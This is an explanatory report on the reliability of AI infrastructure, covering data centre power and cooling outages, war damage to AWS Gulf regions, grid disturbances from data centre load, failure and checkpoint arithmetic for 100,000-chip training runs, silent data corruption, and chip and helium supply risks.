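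Google had met this problem before. In Paris in April 2023, cooling water leaked into a room of backup batteries and started a fire, and the fire service ordered a shutdown of the whole building. An internal database should have had one copy in each of three buildings, but two were in the building that lost power (Google Cloud, 2023). The database was out for about 13 hours, and the region's login and control systems went down with it. Google then checked where that database kept its copies in every region, but the same mistake, which does no visible harm until a building fails, occurred in a different product three years later.

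The London report also describes redundancy that worked. Bigtable database customers who kept copies in several zones, with enough spare capacity, switched to another copy automatically. A preliminary version of the report lists Vertex AI Prediction, which runs customers' AI models, among the products with unexpected problems.

### Cooling needs backup power too

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so a data centre without cooling has to shut down even if its power supply is working. At a Google site in the Netherlands in July 2026, a tiny electrical disturbance cut some of the power and stopped all of the cooling.

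The grid voltage dropped for 3 milliseconds, less than a sixth of a cycle of the European mains. According to Google Cloud (2026), the breakers on both feeds tripped because the disturbance came from a part of the grid they shared. For backup, the site had diesel rotary units, in which a heavy spinning mass supplies power while a diesel engine starts. The unit on side B took over smoothly, but the one on side A failed because of faulty electrical components.

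Three rows of servers then switched automatically from side A to side B. Two switched successfully, but the third tripped an overload breaker and lost all power. Google traced this to a discrepancy in how it had deployed the load. In a 2N system, each side normally carries about half the load, so too many servers on one row can go unnoticed until one side has to power them all.

The cooling failed separately. The chillers, which cool the water, still had electricity, but their controller had gone offline during the voltage drop, so the pumps stopped and never got the signal to restart. The chillers then shut down because no water was flowing through them. A second cooling system was unavailable because of construction work. About two hours after the disturbance, the hall reached 44°C, and staff shut down the machines they could still reach.

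Cooling recovered after 4 hours and 41 minutes, once staff had switched the pumps to manual. Services were disrupted for 14 hours and 55 minutes. Cheap parts caused the failure, and only a few dozen customers lost service. The facility team's temporary fix was a portable battery unit for the chiller controllers.

In both London and the Netherlands, planned work had already removed one of two redundant systems, and an automatic controller then failed to start another. A test reveals such hidden faults only if it reproduces the conditions of a real failure.

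In Frankfurt in October 2024, an electrical arc in a power distribution unit cut some of the power and weakened the cooling at a Google data centre. Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP services impacted in the europe-west3-c zone* (2024) puts the duration at 7 hours and 39 minutes. In Ohio in March 2025, the mains failed and then the batteries failed, which took a Google zone down for 6 hours and 10 minutes, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted*. Weather can also affect several companies at once. ZDNET's *The UK heat wave brings down some Oracle and Google Cloud operations* describes how record temperatures in July 2022 disrupted cooling at Google's and Oracle's London data centres on the same day. A company that used one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

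Cooling is more urgent for AI chips because they produce so much heat in so little space. If a rack uses 100 kilowatts and its cooling loop holds 50 litres of water, the water warms by about one degree every two seconds once the loop stops shedding heat, or 30 degrees in about a minute. The Dutch hall, by contrast, took two hours to reach 44°C. Liquid-cooled racks therefore need battery power for their pumps as well as their servers, or the servers have to shut down almost at once.

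### When a whole region is the target

Drone strikes on AWS data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that one cause can affect several zones in the same region.

On 1 March, objects hit an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS as saying that firefighters had cut off both the mains power and the generators. Firefighters did much the same in Paris. Extra generators don't help in these cases because firefighters shut them off too.

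AWS's main storage service, S3, can survive the loss of one zone. It kept working normally after the UAE region lost its first zone, according to the AWS post in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). When a second of the three zones went down, customers began to see high failure rates for reads and writes. The third zone still had power, but some services there also had problems because they depended on the other two. In Bahrain, a drone landed near a facility and damaged it.

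AWS described structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from fighting the fires. It advised customers to move their work to other regions, suggesting the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Bahrain and the UAE were each other's nearest AWS regions, but neither was a safe backup for the other because the same war had damaged both.

The design also assumed that outages would be short. A zone that loses power for a few hours will probably recover before another fails, but a zone that takes months to repair leaves its region exposed to a second failure the whole time. Bahrain's first zone was still out when a second zone failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS concluded in September that it could not restore access to data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones.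 AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" ("AZ" stands for availability zone).

Most customers had left Bahrain by April because AWS had urged them to after the first strike. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which reproduces AWS's status posts, includes AWS's statement that most UAE customers had resumed operations elsewhere using backups or data that was still accessible. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports permanent losses for some customers. A company running a finished AI model could copy it to another continent in advance and restart it there. Its conversation records and documents would survive only if the company had also been copying them out of the region, which laws that keep data inside a country can prevent.

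### When data centres leave the grid together

Backup power can also cause problems on the grid. If a grid fault makes many data centres switch to their own power at the same moment, a large share of demand disappears. Power plants are then producing more than customers are using, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise.

On 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centres in the world. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line several times, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances* summarises the investigation by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the local voltage dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts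 moved to backup power after their own protection systems, rather than the utility, disconnected them from the grid.

Grid frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 107% of normal before operators removed some equipment that was raising it. Neither change was dangerous, but grid operators had planned for suddenly losing large power stations, not large customers. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* reports that NERC compared a 1,500-megawatt disconnection with a change in output at a large nuclear plant.

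The repeated faults mattered because some UPS systems cover a single voltage dip with batteries and then return to the grid, but after several dips in about a minute they move the building to its own power until someone switches it back. This is sensible for one building, but when dozens of buildings on the same part of the grid do it, they all disconnect at once.

On 22 July 2026, a routine disturbance on a transmission line led data centres using nearly 3,900 megawatts to switch to their own generators, according to PJM (2026), which operates the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States. It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history, about two and a half times the size of the 2024 event. In *Large Load Risk*, Henry (2026), an engineer at the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, gives a lower figure of roughly 3,000 megawatts and notes that the frequency spiked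 across the whole eastern grid and took longer than usual to return to normal.

Grid operators have trouble predicting these events. NERC asked utilities about the risk in September 2025 and issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, in May 2026. NERC (2026) found that the organisations running the grid generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with computing sites. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77% of the 33,282 megawatts of operating data centre load NERC examined would behave in a disturbance. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) adds that planning studies had predicted none of the numerous load losses NERC has analysed since 2022.

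The obvious remedy is to require data centres to stay connected through short faults, as Texas has done and as PJM proposed in November 2026. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, responds that rules should take account of what the equipment can do and shouldn't single out one industry. It has a point about the equipment, since a server without batteries can't run on a quarter of its normal voltage. But most of these sites already have batteries that can carry them through a 66-millisecond dip. The rules could let them use the batteries and then require them to return to the grid, though not all at once, since Henry points out that a sudden return would also disturb the grid.

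### Power swings from training

An AI training run can make a data centre's power demand jump up and down even when nothing is wrong. Thousands of chips repeatedly calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. A web service's demand changes much more smoothly because its many users are doing unrelated things.

Suppose a training cluster uses 200 megawatts while calculating and 80 while exchanging results. Its demand would change by 120 megawatts every few seconds or several times a second, depending on the model. If the run crashes, demand falls and stays down. NERC lists AI training first among its examples of computing loads that concern it, ahead of cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres.

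A swing of 120 megawatts is small for the eastern US grid but serious for a site running on its own generators. Diesel engines and gas turbines take time to speed up and slow down, and they can trip if demand changes too quickly. A backup system that passes its test with a steady load might therefore fail during a training run. Operators can smooth the swings with batteries, or by having the chips do pointless work during pauses in training, which wastes electricity.

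### Building AI sites with less backup

Some AI sites have less backup power than a conventional data centre. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its new AI data centre in Atlanta would have no on-site generators or UPS systems for its GPUs. It had chosen a site with a reliable grid, and argued that leaving out the equipment saved money and construction time.

The case for going without full backup is strongest for training, since a training run can restart from a checkpoint. Suppose a site's chips and buildings cost $5 billion and last five years. Each idle hour then wastes about $114,000. If full backup costs $100 million and lasts ten years, it must prevent about 88 idle hours a year to pay for itself. A grid connection that is available 99.9% of the time is down for less than nine hours a year. Even if recovery made every outage 4.6 times as long, as in London, the site would lose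 only about 40 hours a year. These figures are invented, but the result would change only if the backup cost less than half as much or the grid were down more than twice as long.

Serving users is different because they notice an outage immediately. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an estimate by the software company New Relic that a high-impact outage costs a business $1.85 million per hour on average. At that rate, the same backup pays for itself if it prevents about five and a half hours of outage a year. Serving can also move to another site if that site has spare capacity and is on a different grid.

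Backup equipment also adds parts that can go wrong, such as generator controllers that can be misconfigured. But a site with no backup loses power every time the grid does, and the London halls would have lost power sooner without their batteries.

Relying on the grid may also become riskier in a few years. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that the grid operator PJM has asked federal regulators to let it cut off certain new data centres before households during shortages. The rule would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect without securing their own supply by June 2027. PJM's July 2026 auction for power in 2028–29 fell about 6,800 megawatts short of what it needs for reliability.

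In May 2026, a federal order allowed PJM to call on large sites with their own backup generators as a last resort before rolling blackouts. Such a site could keep working through a shortage if its generators started and could run for many hours. An AI site that had left out generators to save money would have to stop, probably when other sites on the same grid were also short of power.

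## How does one failed chip stop a training run on 100,000 chips?

One failed chip stops a training run on 100,000 chips because all the chips are working on a single calculation, and none can continue without the others' results. Power failures like the one in London are rare, but failures of individual chips, cables and memory would stop a cluster of this size dozens of times a day.

### Every chip waits for the others

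Training repeats a cycle called a step, which takes about 20 seconds in Meta's largest runs. The operator divides the chips into groups, each holding a full copy of the model spread over hundreds or thousands of chips. In each step, every group processes its own share of the training text and computes gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's numbers to help it predict that text better. The groups then combine their gradients over the network and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical.

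*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this exchange needs a contribution from every group, and that a group usually can't finish if one of its chips is missing, so one dead chip leaves all the others waiting. With no spares, the run needs every server to be working. If 12,500 servers of eight chips each were available 99.99% of the time, they would all be working at once only 29% of the time.

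A part that only slows down also delays all the other chips, often without setting off an alarm. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. It also cites an estimate that if each chip's network link failed only once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure in less than half an hour.

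### How often something breaks

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or about nine a day in total. Hardware caused 78% of them. The GPUs' memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%, followed by devices on the PCIe bus, which connects GPUs and storage drives inside a server, at 18.0%. Faulty GPU computation had once been the top cause, but fell to 7.4% after Meta fixed specific faults and aggressively removed misbehaving chips. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions. The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time training.

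Operators can sometimes replace a chip before it fails. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system at ByteDance that predicts one kind of GPU memory failure. Four in five of its warnings were correct in a two-day check.

Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes. The smaller job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 servers, so that rate would give about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Lee and colleagues start from Meta's earlier Llama 3 run, which had about four interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The table compares the three rates, using Meta's estimate of ten minutes lost per failure.

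| Basis | Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, scaled up | 2.3 | 50 minutes | 80% |
| Llama 3, scaled up | About 4 | 29 minutes | 65% |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 (implied) | 18 minutes | 44% |

Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. That figure would mean each server fails nearly three times as often in the larger cluster. This is possible if the cluster is newer or less thoroughly tested, but Lee and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the time between failures shrank only in proportion to the number of GPUs. The 44% is therefore probably pessimistic for a cluster as well maintained as the 32,000-GPU one.

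### Why a restart takes ten minutes

The ten-minute figure comes from Meta's tests with up to 98,000 GPUs, which were so expensive that Meta could measure each size only once. The system first has to replace the failed GPU. This can take up to five minutes if it returns all the GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requests a new set. Keeping a few GPUs on standby removes most of that delay until the spares run out.

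All the GPUs then have to reconnect to each other, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart takes several minutes instead of 20 seconds, because the software has to load data and compile code.

Larger clusters therefore fail more often and take longer to restart. Lee and colleagues project that a cluster of 600,000 GPUs would fail every five minutes and might need more than an hour for each restart, so a run on it would almost never complete a step.

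### How often to save

After a restart, the run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats everything since. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but each one can pause the run while the chips copy out their data. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, write the time lost per failure as:

lost time = (T_f / T_c) × T_s + T_c / 2 + T_r

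Here T_f is the mean time between failures, T_c the interval between checkpoints, T_s the time a save takes and T_r the time to recover. The first term is the number of saves between failures times the length of each. The second is the repeated work, because a failure strikes halfway between two checkpoints on average. A longer interval shrinks the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval with the smallest total loss, known as the Young-Daly interval:

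T_c = √(2 × T_s × T_f)

If a save takes 30 seconds and a failure comes every 18 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 0.5 × 18), or about 4.2 minutes. The run then spends about 2.1 minutes saving between failures and repeats about 2.1 minutes of work after each failure. Meta's 44% doesn't count this time. Saving and repeating work would take about three of the eight minutes between a recovery and the next failure, and useful time would fall to about 27%.

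Many systems now copy the data to ordinary memory and let training resume while a background process sends it to storage. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that this and other changes shortened the pause in training during a save by 77%. By the formula, that would roughly halve both the best interval between saves and the total time lost to saving and repeating work.

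The exact interval between checkpoints matters little. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster on which runs ended abnormally once every 56 hours on average. In the main phase of training, each save took an estimated 18 seconds, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes. Saving checkpoints and redoing lost work took 2.2% of the time, and the best interval would have reduced that only to about 1.3%.

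The Young-Daly formula assumes that recovery is short compared with the time between failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of Meta's research clusters, found it accurate to within about 5% even for hypothetical jobs on 8,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, recovery takes more than half of the 18 minutes. Saxena and colleagues derive a formula that maximises the share of useful time instead:

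T_c = T_s + √(2 × (T_f + T_r) × T_s + T_s²)

This gives an interval of 5.8 minutes instead of 4.2, but by their measure of useful time the gain is only about half a percentage point. The bigger problem is the recovery time, which no choice of interval can reduce. Even if saves took no time, a run that spends ten minutes of every 18 restarting would be idle more than half the time.

The formula also assumes that failures happen at random. On Lablup's 63-server cluster, three servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job, often because operators had noticed it running slowly. *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator for AI clusters, also attributes most of the recurring failures to a small share of servers. Removing a few bad machines may therefore help more than adjusting the checkpoint interval.

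### Training on without the failed group

Meta's remedy is to let the rest of the cluster continue while one group recovers. In its full-scale test, Meta divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, spread over four buildings, and deliberately killed one group. A failure is handled as follows:

1. The healthy GPUs wait for the failed group's gradients. After 60 seconds, they treat the group as lost.
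2. Within each healthy group, a lead GPU asks the others whether they all finished exchanging gradients. If so, the group updates its copy of the model. Otherwise it discards the gradients and retries the step.
3. The 11 remaining groups reconnect to each other and carry on training.
4. The failed group replaces its broken GPU, restarts and reports that it is behind.
5. At the start of the next step, say step 100, the recovering group copies the model as it stood after step 99 directly from healthy GPUs. The others are training on step 100 meanwhile.
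6. At the end of the step, the recovering group contributes a gradient of zero. It receives the combined gradient and applies it, which makes its copy identical to the others.

Meta needed new software for the exchange because Nvidia's standard library requires a fixed list of participants. In Meta's version, ordinary processors control the list while the GPUs still move the data. Its speed was close to that of Nvidia's library.

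The change shrinks the failure domain from the whole cluster to one group. The other 11 groups keep running with less data per step, which is a form of graceful degradation. Meta puts the total stall at three minutes per failure. The remaining seven minutes of recovery then run at 11/12 of full speed, so useful time is (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18, or 80%. (The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

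The test itself didn't go quite that well. Dropping the group took about three minutes, and bringing it back stalled the others for another 100 seconds. A system that prevents sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds to the first delay when all the GPUs stopped at once, and a software bug added another 45. Meta says it has a solution to the first problem and has fixed the second, but it had not repeated the test. With the stalls it measured, useful time would be about 72%.

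The benefit also depends on the disputed failure rate. At one failure every 50 minutes, the same arithmetic gives 93% with the remedy and 80% without it. The difference is still large on 100,000 GPUs, but the ordinary method would be workable.

Dropping groups changes how much data the model sees in each step, which might make the model worse. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs with models that used three billion parameters at a time and 500 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one). In the harshest test, it removed three groups at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. Progress fluctuated more over short periods, but the final models did about as well as the baseline on training loss (a measure of prediction error) and on four sets of test text. Reducing the size of the updates while groups were missing smoothed out the fluctuations.

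This is reasonable evidence that the method works at small scale. But the models Meta wants to train use 70 to 900 billion parameters at a time, and Meta concedes that extrapolating that far is questionable. It adds that almost nobody can afford to repeat a full-scale run for comparison.

### Looser ways to train

Google has tested a design in which groups of chips don't wait for each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each group trains separately and sends pieces of its model to a central program. After a short wait, the program merges whatever has arrived and sends the result back. A crashed group contributes nothing until it returns.

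Google's simulation assumes that each chip is interrupted once a year, so one of 150,000 chips would be interrupted every three and a half minutes. A conventional run that can drop and re-add chips would do useful work 88% of the time, and a run split into eight independent groups would do so 98% of the time. With 2.4 million chips, the figures fall to 40% and 80%. The conventional run does much better here than in Meta's account, despite more frequent failures, because Google assumes that reorganising the chips takes tens of seconds instead of ten minutes.

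In experiments with simulated failures, the resulting models scored about the same as conventionally trained ones. The largest model in the study had nine billion parameters, and the real hardware consisted of thousands of chips, not millions. The central program is also a critical dependency. Google splits it into several parts and runs it on ordinary processors, which it considers much more stable.

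Classic redundancy is another option. If three groups process every share of the data, the run survives the loss of any two but does three times the work. Lee and colleagues propose duplicating work only when failures make it necessary, but their method still needs two to three times the normal computation. In their simulation of 600,000 GPUs, it finished training 40% to 50% sooner than full duplication. At 100,000 GPUs, however, Meta's approach of temporarily doing without a group seems to need far less extra computation.

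### Chips that give wrong results

A faulty chip can also keep running and produce wrong numbers, which engineers call silent data corruption. The run doesn't stop, so the errors can spread through the shared gradients to every copy of the model.

Numerical errors, including silent corruption, caused 37 of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, counting only the errors Meta noticed. Meta traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held those parameters.

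Most such faults may do little harm. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) simulated a permanently defective GPU in 7,664 small training runs. Depending on the number format and model size, 57% to 76% of the runs produced a model that predicted text about as well as one trained without faults. Faults that corrupted no more than 1% of steps had no detectable effect on how well the model predicted text.

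The other runs crashed or produced a worse model. With one 16-bit number format, 17% of the smaller model's runs crashed and 11% finished with a clearly changed score. With an 8-bit format, 42% crashed but only 0.5% finished with a clearly changed score. A crash is arguably the better outcome because the operator notices it. Some models with near-normal prediction scores still did worse on reading and reasoning tests. The models had at most 355 million parameters, so the percentages may not hold for a large run.

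The standard check skips an update if it finds an invalid result, such as zero divided by zero, but it misses wrong results that are still valid numbers. Watching for sudden jumps in the training loss also misses some errors. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of small models. The most lasting damage came from errors in the calculation that determines which earlier words the model pays attention to, and these barely moved the loss at first. Errors elsewhere caused large jumps that faded.

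Other methods compare results that ought to agree:

- Repeat a suspicious step. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flag potentially harmful updates and recompute the latest step. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.
- Repeat only the riskiest calculations. Xia and colleagues do this for the attention calculation and, for most of the rest, compare each worker with the others, which hold the same model. Their full set of protections made training 1.65% to 6.76% slower.
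- Run the same job on different servers. Meta gives servers identical data, forces the software to calculate in exactly the same way each time, and looks for a server whose result differs.

Repeating a calculation on the same chip catches a temporary error, but a permanent defect can give the same wrong answer twice. Meta's comparison between servers avoids this problem, though a defect that appears only at certain temperatures or with certain data may not show up during the test.

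Slow detection also makes checkpoints less reliable, because every checkpoint saved after the error contains it. Saxena and colleagues therefore advise keeping more than one checkpoint. If a run saves every 4.2 minutes and the operator takes a day to find a corrupt chip, about 340 checkpoints may be bad, and the operator has to go back to one from before the fault or repair the damaged numbers directly.

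### When a chip fails while serving users

A finished model answering questions also needs every chip in its group, but recovery is simpler. Its weights no longer change, so the system can reload them from storage and needs no checkpoints.

*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei avoids a full restart. The test used DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model, on 80 chips. This type of model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

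When a chip fails, the system moves that chip's conversations to other chips. The server's ordinary memory still holds the text of each question and the answer so far, so another chip reprocesses that text and continues from there. The remaining chips then reconnect without the failed one.

If the failed chip held experts, the system can use copies on other chips, load the lost experts onto a chip that was doing something else, or continue without them. Losing one in 32 experts barely affected accuracy. A full restart took 83.1 seconds, while the quick recovery took 10.2. The slowest option, loading experts from disk, still took over a third less time than a full restart. The method handles only single-chip failures, so a fault that takes out several servers requires other remedies.

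Wrong answers are harder to recover from because, as in Anthropic's 2025 incident, nothing signals that they are wrong. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses errors that come from the serving software instead of the chips. It runs a model on the suspect software and on a trusted version, then compares the intermediate results to find where they diverge. Its first diagnosis was right for 80% of a set of real past errors, and it also found four new ones, which the software's developers confirmed. It needs someone to suspect a problem first, and a trusted version to compare against.

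## What happens if new chips stop arriving?

If new chips stopped arriving, existing AI systems would keep running because chips wear out slowly, but growth would end within months. This could happen because nearly every leading AI chip passes through the same few companies.

### From design to finished chip

An AI chip is really a package of several chips. Logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. The main steps, and the companies that dominate them, are:

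- Design. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the leading AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that these four took over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025.
- Logic dies. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older kinds of chip, reached 75% in the third quarter of 2026, against about 6.4% for Samsung, according to figures that Lahiri reports in *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*
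- Lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the extreme ultraviolet machines of the Dutch company ASML can print the finest features, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.
- HBM. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. Kim, in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*, puts Micron's share in the mid-teens, which leaves roughly 85% to the two Korean companies.
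- Packaging, which joins the dies to the memory. Virtually all high-end AI chips use a TSMC process called CoWoS, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.
- Gases. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers and find leaks. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply in 2025. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases there, up from 46% four years earlier, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

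Failures at some of these steps would take much longer to affect chip production than failures at others. If ASML stopped delivering machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they own as long as they could service them. But helium gets used up, so a factory that runs out has to stop.

AI companies can also absorb a shortage more easily at some production steps than at others. The four designers used about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025, and the rest went into phones, PCs and other products. If TSMC lost a tenth of its logic capacity, AI designers could probably outbid phone makers for what remained. But they already take nearly all the HBM and advanced packaging, so a shortfall in either would cut AI chip production by almost the same proportion.

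### Rival chips from the same factories

Anthropic's use of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips helped to contain its software faults in 2025, but it gives much less protection against a supply halt. TSMC makes the logic dies for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, and AMD's leading chips come from TSMC too. These chips also need HBM from the same three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In the beta-factor model, beta for these chips is close to 1 if the cause is a stoppage at TSMC.

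Nvidia does sell one AI chip from a different factory. Only Samsung makes Nvidia's Groq 3 processors, which entered full production in August 2026, according to ANI's *Nvidias Groq 3 LPX chip pushes Samsung foundry closer to profitability* (2026). They only run finished models, and Nvidia designed them to work alongside its GPUs, which handle training. If either factory stopped, customers who use both kinds of chip could still buy one of them, but neither factory makes the other's design.

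### How quickly would the existing chips run out?

A company that has 100,000 chips, loses 9% of them each year and can't buy replacements would have about 75,000 left after three years (100,000 × 0.91³).

Tom's Hardware extrapolated the 9% annual GPU failure rate from 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training run, in which faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 220 interruptions among 16,384 GPUs. The market researcher TrendForce repeated the figure. Interruptions can outnumber dead chips, because many faulty GPUs work again after a restart and one bad chip can interrupt a run several times.

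A better figure comes from Delta, a supercomputer that Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. A GPU's memory has spare rows that replace defective ones, and the chip is permanently faulty if this repair fails. According to *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, the repair failed eight times among 608 H100 GPUs in 146 days, which is 3.3% a year. This counts only one kind of permanent failure, so the rate for all kinds is probably higher. The page's estimate is 4%.

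| Yearly loss | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (interruptions in Meta's run) | 91,000 | 75,400 | 62,400 |
| 4% (estimate for all permanent failures) | 96,000 | 88,500 | 81,500 |
| 3.3% (measured memory failures) | 96,700 | 90,400 | 84,600 |

Eight failures is a small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.5% a year. Even at 6.5%, the company would still have about 82,000 chips after three years. Machines also stay in use for a long time. Goedecke notes that Google has reported eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation, and that the head of AWS said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. AWS may have replaced some of the chips in those servers, though.

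Missed growth would reduce a company's chip count much more than wear would. Epoch AI's year-end figures for TSMC's packaging capacity imply about 310,000 wafers in 2024, 650,000 in 2025 and a million in 2026. The 2026 figure is slightly more than the previous two years combined, so the number of AI chips in use is roughly doubling every year. If deliveries stopped for a year, a company that expected to grow from 100,000 chips to 200,000 would lose 3,300 to wear and miss out on 100,000 new ones, leaving it with about 96,700.

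If only the logic factories stopped, chips would keep arriving for about ten weeks, because a logic die leaves the factory that long before the finished chip ships. Nvidia also had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at cost, but only $8.8 billion of that was finished products. The rest still had to go through factories. For comparison, the four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

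A halt would make old chips more valuable. According to estimates in Fortune (2026), an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost over $4,400 in its fourth. The hardware still worked, but newer chips did far more computing with the same electricity. If no newer chips were available, operators would have little reason to retire the old ones.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The nearest thing to a halt so far is the memory shortage of 2026, caused mainly by demand from AI. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more than twice as much as the earlier H200. Memory replaced packaging as the main bottleneck in 2025, and by May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out. Big cloud companies then signed multi-year contracts and increased their orders of ordinary server memory.

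Revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, rose 24.5% from the previous quarter to more than $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to udn's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Revenue from flash memory, which stores data in drives and phones, rose 23% to about five times its level a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026*. The price of flash per bit rose about 16% over the quarter and shipments only 6%, so most of the extra revenue came from higher prices.

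Buyers of cheap phones and PCs were among the first to cut back, as rising memory prices made those products more expensive. AI companies suffered less, even though their demand had caused the shortage. In the second quarter, ordinary DRAM prices surged while HBM prices were lower than a year earlier, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share*. Apple was reportedly lobbying the US government to let it use memory from the Chinese company CXMT.

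Nvidia reserved wafers, packaging and memory early, while Google was slower to secure components, according to TrendForce's analysis in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. Chinese buyers had already lost most of their access to HBM at the end of 2024, when the United States tightened its export controls, which take advantage of how concentrated this supply chain is.

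The memory shortage made expansion more expensive, but machines already in service had their memory and kept running. Epoch AI expects high-bandwidth memory to stay scarce through 2027, and Micron's chief executive expects memory shortages to continue beyond that. Most new flash capacity won't open until 2029 or later.

### Helium and the Gulf war

The war that damaged AWS's data centres in March 2026 also cut off much of the world's helium. After Iranian strikes on Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex, the state energy company stopped production there and declared on 2 March that it couldn't meet its contracts. Qatar ships nearly all its helium through the Strait of Hormuz, which the war had closed to most shipping. Prices on the short-term market more than doubled, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, and one American supplier told a customer to expect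 no more than half its usual supply. Repairs at Ras Laffan could take up to five years.

In March, the China sales head of VAT, a Swiss maker of chipmaking components, told Reuters that the helium shortage was already affecting production at VAT and other companies (*Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say*, 2026). Another executive reported delays to raw materials from Israel.

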